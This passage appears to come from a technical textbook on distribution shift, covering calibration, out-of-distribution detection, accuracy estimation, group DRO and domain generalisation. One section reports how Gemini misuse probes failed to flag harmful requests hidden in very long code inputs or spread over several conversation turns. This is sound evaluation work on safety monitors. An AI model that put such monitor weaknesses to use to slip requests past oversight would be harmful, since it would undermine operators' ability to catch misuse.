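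Human writing changes too. Recent text may contain AI writing, so Ren and colleagues used older abstracts to simulate the effect of this change. They trained a detector on human writing from 2010 and tested it on later years. It correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A detector that also learned from unlabelled text of the year in question scored 90.2% for 2010 and 89.8% for 2020. A popular method for estimating how much of a collection is machine-written gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, when the true figure must have been close to zero. Researchers who use such methods to measure the spread of AI writing could therefore mistake ordinary changes in style for AI use.

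Developers can keep up with new language models more easily than with new human writing. They can generate as many labelled examples as they like from a new model, but verified human text from after 2022 is expensive, and people paid to write it may not write as they normally would.

### Misuse probes at Google DeepMind

The input to a classifier can also change by getting longer. Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to its language model Gemini. Having a second language model read every request is costly, so the company uses probes, which are small classifiers that take the first model's internal activations as input. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little cost. The probe also uses representations from one of the largest pretrained models in use.

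Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe what happened when they trained probes on short requests and tested them on very long ones, in which the harmful request sat before, after or among whole repositories of computer code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives error rates in percent:

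| Classifier | Harmful short requests missed | Harmful long requests missed | Harmless long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
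| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores +4, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In an input of 100 tokens, the average is +1.5 and the probe raises an alarm. In an input of 100,000 tokens, the average is almost −1 and it doesn't. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it has learned are important, but hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can still outweigh them.

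Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this but makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3.0% of the harmful long requests, though its training data included no long inputs.

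Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. The original probe therefore had enough capacity for the task but lacked the right training data, as BERT did on HANS. The short and long sets contained different harmful requests, which could explain some of the change in error rates, but hardly the jump from 10% to 88%, because combining the scores differently almost eliminates it.

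A probe design that works on long inputs may still fail under other shifts. Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations whose harmful purpose emerges only over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of these, even though its training data included conversations of this type, while the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The researchers conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. They also report wide margins of error, and the differences among their best probes were not statistically significant.

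Prompting a general model does not fully solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models tested, missed more than half of the harmful long requests, even though it had not been fitted to a training set of short requests.

### When the users change

A language model that writes answers has no fixed list of labels, but its users' requests can also drift away from those it trained on. Seegmiller and Preum studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on requests and answers from one period, group of users or place. They then compared each model's answers to requests from a different period, group or place with those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from that new setting. GPT-4o judged which answer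 was better.

| What changed | Oracle's answer better | Oracle's answer worse |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

(The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.)

The first column averages 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a performance drop of "73% average loss". This is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy. A model whose answers were always very slightly worse could lose every comparison.

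When the data changed over time, the two models performed fairly similarly. They shared much of their training data, because the oracle's covered all months up to the test month, including those the other model had trained on. They shared less when the user group or place changed, and there the oracle did much better. Repeated requests may explain part of that gap. The researchers kept the oracle's training requests separate from the test requests, but they do not say that they kept the users separate, and they found that heavy users often reused the same template. An oracle trained on some of a person's requests may have learned how to handle that person's other requests, much as an X-ray classifier can learn to recognise a patient.

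The measured size of the shift was a poor predictor of how much the models' performance fell. MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat. It was 0.54 for changes over time, 0.61 between user groups and 0.05 between places. User groups differed less than time periods by this measure, but the models lost about twice as many comparisons when the shift was between user groups.

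### Omitted variables

A measure computed from text can also miss a difference that matters. The usual way to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data is to reweight the old labelled examples until they resemble the new ones. But reweighting can only match what the numerical representation of the text captures. That representation may lose information that a human reader would notice, and it doesn't include facts outside the text, such as what the writer intended. Lin and colleagues call the result omitted variable bias.

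Suppose a classifier of online comments correctly classifies 90% of sincere comments and 50% of sarcastic ones. If 10% of comments on the old site are sarcastic and 40% on the new site are, its accuracy is 86% on the old site and 74% on the new one. If the representation does not encode sarcasm and the comments are otherwise alike, the two sites look identical in it. Reweighting the old site's examples to match the new site then gives each example a weight of 1, so the estimated accuracy on the new site is still 86%.

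Lin and colleagues adapt a bound on this bias from work on causal inference:

$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the classifier's loss from the representation, and ν grows as the weights become more uneven. A developer can estimate both. C_Y measures how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the loss, and C_D measures how much they would add to the differences between the two distributions. ρ measures how closely these two effects are correlated. In the example, where each misclassification counts as a loss of 1, σ is about 0.347, ν is 1, C_Y is about 0.346, and C_D and ρ are both 1. The bound is therefore 0.12, which equals the estimate's error of 12 points.

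C_Y, C_D and ρ depend on variables nobody has measured, so the developer must assume values for them. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by hiding some known features and measuring their effect. They tested the approach on GPT-4.1, with MATH as the old data and MATH-Perturb as the new. The standard reweighted estimate was too optimistic for both kinds of altered problem, and more so for those whose logic had changed. The worst-case estimate reached the true score once the researchers assumed the omitted variables were strong enough. But they found that strength by raising it until the two scores matched, which a developer without labels for the new data could not do.

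## Can a classifier tell when its predictions are no longer reliable?

A drop in accuracy does less harm if the wrong predictions come with low confidence, because the developer can pass those cases to a person. Most classifiers output a number that looks like a probability of being right. A neural network computes a raw score for each label, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

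### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort N predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B_s, averaged over the bins in proportion to their size:

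$$\text{ECE}=\sum_s\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence and 80% of them are right, a gap of 15 points. If it makes another 1,000 at 60% confidence and 65% of those are right, the second gap is 5 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all 2,000 predictions is the average of the two gaps, 10 points.

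A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a classifier useful. If 30% of a clinic's patients are sick, a program that labels every patient "healthy" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero.

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant T before the softmax. With two labels and T = 2.1, a confidence of 95% becomes 80% and 99% becomes 90%. The predicted labels stay the same. Developers choose T using held-out data from the original distribution, so it may be wrong for data from another distribution.

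### Calibration as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on images, text and advertising data. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. In the data for a model that predicts ad clicks, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones. The table gives the ECE in points across all the shifted versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of those versions exceeded.

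| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

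(Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages many such predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, with different random initial weights.)

Calibration got worse under every method as the shift grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on the original test data and under mild shifts, but its calibration error rose steeply as the shift grew, and on the ad data it was worse than no correction. Good calibration on in-distribution data therefore did not carry over to shifted data. Ensembles did best on most measures and datasets, although dropout had a lower expected calibration error on the ad data. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help under medium and strong shifts, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from its size alone.

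A likely reason is that separately trained networks make different mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. If three of five networks are 95% confident that a picture shows a cat and two are 95% confident that it shows a dog, the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is only 59%. But if all five have learned the same shortcut, they agree, and the ensemble is as overconfident as any one of them.

Even ensembles did badly on some inputs from classes absent from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then added 60 other classes to the test. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

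These networks had no pretraining. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports the average confidence and accuracy on shifted data of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, after fine-tuning. Temperature scaling left a small gap between the two on one shift and a large gap on another. On product reviews, the gap fell from 8.0 points to 2.4, while on toxic comments from different demographic groups, it fell from 16.8 points to 11.0. (The ECE must be at least as large as this gap, since overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another.) The pretrained detectors of AI-written text discussed earlier did worse, as they were extremely confident on new topics but gave many wrong answers.

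### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An alternative to correcting the confidence is to try to flag inputs that are unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Some detectors use the softmax confidence, others use the largest raw score, and others use the distance between the network's internal representation of an input and its representations of the training examples.

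Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is a different task from detecting errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that tells apes from bears. A picture of a kind of ape that was absent from training is unfamiliar, but the classifier may well label it correctly. Suppose a classifier gets 45 of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags only the 100 unfamiliar inputs, so it discards 80 correct predictions and misses 45 of the 65 errors.

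Spurious features produce errors that a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs is likely to miss. A photo of a waterbird in a forest contains nothing new, since the training set had plenty of both. The classifier's confidence may not help either. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that in CelebA, where few men are blond, ordinary models tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence.

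If an input's true label is not among the classifier's classes, every prediction is wrong, so flagging the input is always right. Most work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests only this case. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from several research fields on a wider range of shifts and scored them by how well they separated right predictions from wrong ones. They used the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is calculated by adding predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, and averaging the error rates after each addition. With four predictions of which only the third is wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 14.6%. If the wrong prediction came last, the average would be 6.3%.

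The table gives this average in percent for three methods applied to a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance is a version of the distance method that accounts for how much the training examples vary in each direction.

| Test data | Softmax confidence | Largest raw score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new camera traps | 7.1 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 6.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
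| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers | 40.4 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with other objects | 20.8 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| House numbers mixed with CIFAR-10 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The specialised detectors were often slightly ahead in the last three rows, where the added images belong to unknown classes. On the other shifts they were mostly level or behind, sometimes far behind. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the plain softmax score across a realistic range of failures.

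They also found that earlier comparisons may have underrated the softmax score because of rounding. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, 32-bit arithmetic rounded the confidence of 82% of predictions to exactly 1, so those predictions could not be ranked by confidence. Using 64-bit arithmetic reduced the average error rate on the original test from 0.35% to 0.10%.

Even the best of these methods, the softmax score, is of limited help under distribution shift. For a smaller network on the tumour slides, the score's average error rate was 1.0% at the original hospitals and 14.3% at the new one. Setting aside the least confident predictions would not have restored the original reliability.

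Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, propose measuring how much a classifier's estimated probabilities would have to change to change its prediction. Suppose a model gives one input a joint probability of 0.09 with label A and 0.01 with label B, and gives a rarer input 0.0009 and 0.0001. Both predictions have 90% confidence, but adding 0.001 to B's probability reverses only the second, so it is less robust. Detavernier and De Bock report that their measure performs better than standard uncertainty scores with small training sets and shifted data. They worked mainly with naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that treat features as independent given the label, so it is unclear how well the measure would work for large networks.

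### Adapting to new data while rejecting new classes

Test-time adaptation methods adjust a classifier to unlabelled inputs during use. Tent, a standard example, changes a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. This can raise accuracy on corrupted images of known classes, but it also raises confidence on images of unknown classes.

Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured both effects in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*. They mixed damaged CIFAR-10 images with equally many damaged pictures of house numbers, which the classifier should reject. AUROC here is the probability that a CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than a house-number image.

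| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, known against unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.779 |
| Tent | 85.3% | 0.700 |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 0.681 |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 0.872 |
| Tent with separate scores for each label | 85.1% | 0.830 |

SoTTA, which adapts only on confident predictions, had the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC. UniEnt was better at rejection because it raises confidence on inputs that seem familiar and lowers it on the others. Li and Shelhamer's own variant of Tent replaces the softmax with a separate score for each label, so all the scores can be low at once.

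Choosing a cut-off is hard even when the AUROC is good. UniEnt rejected 89.5% of the house numbers but accepted and correctly labelled only 65.2% of the known images at the cut-off with the best average of these two accuracies. Cut-offs chosen for the highest accuracy on known classes let nearly all the unknown images through.

The results were much worse on ImageNet with unknown but related objects. With half the images unknown, UniEnt raised accuracy from 18.2% to 35.5%, but its AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing. A vision transformer with another adaptation method, SAR, reached 53.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.685, so the type of network matters a good deal. When Li and Shelhamer tested batches that contained only unknown images, the networks tended to become more confident in their wrong answers as they adapted.

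### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer may not need to know which predictions are wrong, only whether the classifier is still accurate enough to use. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), estimates this in three steps:

1. Measure accuracy on held-out labelled examples from the original distribution. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 90% of those examples exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
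3. Count how many of the new, unlabelled examples exceed 0.7. If 72% do, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

The examples above the threshold need not be the ones the classifier gets right. The method requires only that their share keeps matching the accuracy after the shift. Garg and colleagues compared ATC with two simpler estimates, the average confidence and the rate at which two separately trained networks agree. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling:

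| Shifted data | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Toxic comments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| New subtypes of living things | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| New subtypes of objects | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

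(This version of ATC uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the labels, instead of the largest probability.)

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but an estimate 18 points off is of little use for deciding whether to keep a classifier. The errors were largest when the test data contained subtypes absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a known category.

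When models' accuracies on shifted data are plotted against their accuracies on the original data, the points often fall along a line, but finding that line takes labels from the shifted data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the rates at which pairs of neural networks make the same prediction, which can be measured without labels, fall along nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to convert a model's original accuracy into an estimate for the new data.

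For ImageNetV2, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 on the probit scale, and the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model with 80% accuracy on the original test set, the accuracy line predicts 68.7% on ImageNetV2 and the agreement line predicts 70.7%. Baek and colleagues report average errors of 2 percentage points or less on datasets where the agreement rates form a clear line. On the tumour slides and the camera-trap photographs, neither accuracy nor agreement formed a clear line, so a developer could have seen from the scattered agreement rates that the estimate was unreliable. The two lines matched only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues cannot fully explain why.

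ODP-Bench tested ten methods of this kind on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 models. It used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models by their true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means a reversed ranking.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
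| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Animals, new camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial damage, the main test in earlier studies, and much less well on natural shifts. They did worst where the test set was a group that contradicts a spurious correlation. To check whether testing on any subgroup causes the problem, Yu, Li and colleagues split another dataset by category. The methods worked there, which suggests that the spurious correlation is the cause. The correlation figures for these groups are rough, because each comes from 30 models in six sets of five, and the models within a set differ only in their random seeds.

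Ranking models by accuracy is also easier than estimating each model's accuracy, which is what a developer needs to do. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 percentage points would still have a rank correlation of 1.

Pretraining affected these results too. On one dataset of pictures in four styles, ATC ranked models better if they had started from CLIP than from ordinary training on labelled images. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training makes models less overconfident. However, the agreement method showed the opposite pattern.

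### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that even unlimited labelled original data and unlabelled new data cannot determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data without an assumption about the shift. This is because the new inputs provide information about P(x) but not P(y|x). In the earlier example where everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog", confidence, agreement and distance from the training data do not change.

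The problem also arises with less contrived shifts. Suppose a test flags 90% of sick people and clears 80% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, it flags 55% of patients and is right 85% of the time. A second clinic has no diagnoses yet and knows only that the test flags 27% of its patients. If this is label shift, 10% of them are sick and accuracy is 81%. If it is covariate shift, so that a positive or negative result means the same as before, accuracy is 87%. The 27% figure is consistent with both, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly in one case must be wrong in the other.

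ATC assumes that the share of examples above the threshold falls as fast as accuracy does. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model where a spurious feature becomes less reliable while the core feature keeps its range of values. If the core feature's range shrinks, so that clear-cut examples become rarer, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels rather than a single label, and guarantees that the set will contain the right one as often as the developer chooses, say 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated.

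In the most common version, the developer takes 999 labelled examples that were not used in training. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high score means a poor prediction. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 999 examples, its correct label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when added to their scores, so the set has a 90% chance of including the correct label (or slightly more if there are ties). The guarantee also holds for a poor classifier, but the sets are larger.

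The argument holds only if the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Examples drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, but a distribution shift generally breaks this condition. The guarantee also covers only the average over all inputs. If sets contain the right label for 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, they meet the 90% target when nine cases in ten are easy, but miss it when hard cases become more common.

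If only P(x) has changed and the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, weighting the 999 examples accordingly restores the guarantee. If P(y|x) has changed, weighting the inputs cannot restore it in general, and the developer needs labels from the new distribution.

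## Which training methods reduce the loss, and by how much?

Weighting the calibration examples restored the conformal guarantee because the developer knew how the mix of inputs had changed. How much training methods can help also depends on whether the developer has unlabelled inputs from the new setting, knows which groups the classifier might fail on, or has training data from several settings.

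### Importance weighting

Suppose a hospital has sent the developer X-rays without diagnoses. In importance weighting, the developer multiplies the loss on each training example by

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the old and new data. A domain classifier can estimate this ratio. If it was trained on equally large samples and gives an input an 80% probability of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The average weighted loss is then

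$$\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_x q(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

The right-hand side contains the new inputs but the old p(y|x). Under covariate shift, this is the loss the developer wants to minimise. Under concept shift, it is the wrong loss, because weighting makes photographs of soft drinks from another region count for more but leaves them labelled with the old region's names. The equation also requires shared support, meaning that every input that can occur in the new data could also have occurred in training, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of input with no training examples.

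Uneven weights also make estimates less precise. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training texts are short and 50 are long, but half of the new texts are long. Each short text gets a weight of 0.53 and each long text a weight of 10. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 190, so the 1,000 weighted texts provide roughly the precision of 190 equally weighted ones.

Giving some training examples more weight may also do little for a large neural network, because the network can fit every example almost perfectly, and multiplying a loss of nearly zero by 10 changes it very little. Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton, who found that this method, called importance weighting, had little effect on neural networks trained without regularisation (any restraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely).

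### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sometimes the developer cannot predict the new mix of inputs but can list the groups that might become more common. Average accuracy is then a poor guide, since a classifier that is 98% accurate on 95% of the data and 60% accurate on the rest still averages about 96%.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

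$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Here θ is the classifier's parameters and P_g is the distribution of group g. This protects against every mix of the listed groups, because a mix's average loss can't be higher than the loss of its worst group. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The developer has to label the group of every training example, but not of the examples the model classifies after deployment.

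When Sagawa and colleagues first tried this on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as for ERM. Both networks had fitted the training set almost perfectly, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%. They then compared the methods after tuning each one, with the following accuracies in percent:

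| Dataset | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | Equal sampling: average | Equal sampling: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling is a form of importance weighting that draws training examples from every group equally often. It did nearly as well as group DRO on images but failed on MultiNLI, where the groups are defined by the label and whether the sentence contains a negation.

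Group DRO lowered average accuracy on CelebA by 2.0 points, a drop that looks small but affects many people. Blond men, the smallest group, are 0.85% of the training images. If they are the worst group, their 41-point gain adds only about 0.35 points to the average, so accuracy on everyone else must have fallen by about 2.4 points. By this calculation, group DRO would be more accurate overall only if blond men made up more than about 5% of the images.

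### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes how the whole network trains, which may be unnecessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one to a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. They call this deep feature reweighting (DFR). Its accuracies were:

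| Dataset | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | DFR: average | DFR: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 | 74.9 | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 95.3 | 46.9 | 91.3 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 65.9 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| Toxic comments | 92.1 | 55.6 | 87.2 | 70.1 |

These worst-group figures are within about three points of those the paper lists for group DRO, though DFR uses group labels only for the held-out set.

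The new last layer can use only features that the rest of the network already computes, so ordinary training must have produced good features for recognising birds. Another experiment supports this. A network trained with the usual 95% match between bird and background scored 73.8% in the worst group, but 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 94.0% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary images.

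Some of that skill may have come from pretraining on ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. Their images paired an easy digit with a harder picture, much like those Shah and colleagues used to study simplicity bias. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, retraining the last layer recovered almost all the accuracy that the harder picture allowed. It did not recover that much when the digit always matched the label and the harder picture was a CIFAR-10 photograph. Retraining the last layer therefore works only if the network has learned the core feature, and the developer must also know the spurious feature well enough to collect balanced data.

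### Invariant risk minimisation

Data from several hospitals might reveal an unreliable feature that nobody has named. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training environment. It divides the network into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that uses them, and requires the same w to be the best one in every environment e:

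$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

R^e is the average loss in environment e. This problem is hard to solve, so in practice researchers add a penalty that is zero when no small change to w would lower the loss in any environment.

The standard test asks a classifier to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) relies on colour, which is right 85% of the time on average in training. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) should reject colour because its reliability differs between the two training environments.

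The results are mixed. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports that ERM's loss on one version of this test rose from 0.36 in training to 1.44 on the test data. IRM's test loss was 0.69 with either of two ways of enforcing its constraint. That is much lower than ERM's, but about the same as the loss of a classifier that always gives both labels a 50% probability (ln 2 ≈ 0.69). Such a classifier satisfies the constraint perfectly because it ignores the input and so does equally badly in every environment. The best reference model had a test loss of 0.58.

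*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows a more basic weakness. In its linear model, IRM is guaranteed to find the reliable features only if there are more training environments than dimensions of unreliable features. For example, if the label y is +1 or −1, two unreliable features A and B might average 2y and y at one training hospital and y and 2y at another, with independent noise of variance 1. Their sum averages 3y at both hospitals, so it looks stable. It also predicts the label 98% of the time, compared with 84% for a reliable feature that averages y with the same noise, so IRM favors the sum. If A and B both average −y at a third hospital, the sum is right only 8% of the time.

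Real images may vary in hundreds of ways that don't reliably predict the label, while developers rarely have data from hundreds of environments. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a classifier that almost satisfies the IRM penalty and looks reliable on the training environments, but behaves like ERM on sufficiently different ones. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee reliability under shift, although the proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier.

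### DomainBed and the choice of model

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for new domains, often testing them with different networks and tuning rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed. They compared nine methods on seven image datasets, each time holding out one domain, such as sketches or a camera location, and training on the others. The whole study took 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains for three ways of choosing the training settings:

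| How the researchers chose the settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Accuracy on each training domain when left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Accuracy on the test domain itself | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% (MMD) |

(CORAL and MMD train a network so that its internal features have similar statistics in every domain.)

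No method beat ERM by more than a percentage point on average. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against the earlier 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this is due to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, and acknowledge that the same changes might improve other methods. Unlike on Waterbirds, the groups in Group DRO were whole domains, and the method was tested on a domain it had not seen in training.

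Results on the coloured digits depend on how the model is chosen. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when the researchers chose settings using the training domains, but 70.2% and 58.5% when they used the test domain. On held-out images from the two training environments described above, a rule based on colour scores 85% and one based on shape scores 75%, so a developer would pick the colour rule, which scores 10% on the test domain. Choosing by the test domain avoids this mistake but uses labels the developer is not supposed to have. Without the coloured digits, IRM would trail ERM by about 1.8 points in the last row of the table instead of leading slightly.

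Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, later argued that DomainBed still leaks information about the test domains, because its networks start from pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs. On Office-Home, which shows household objects in four styles, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole network gave 65.5%. On PACS sketches, which look little like ImageNet, training only the last layer gave 45.9% and fine-tuning gave 77.1%. When the networks were pretrained on images without labels, fine-tuning was better on Office-Home too. Fine-tuning may also damage useful pretrained features, so leakage isn't the only possible explanation. But the results suggest that some DomainBed scores measure how well a method preserves its pretraining more than what it learns from several domains.

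Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels or skipping pretraining, and testing each trained model on several domains. When they chose models by accuracy on a single test domain from NICO++, a dataset with varied backgrounds, scores rose by an average of 1.26 points. When they chose one model for three test domains, the rise was 0.72 points. Following their recommendations also changed the ranking of the methods.

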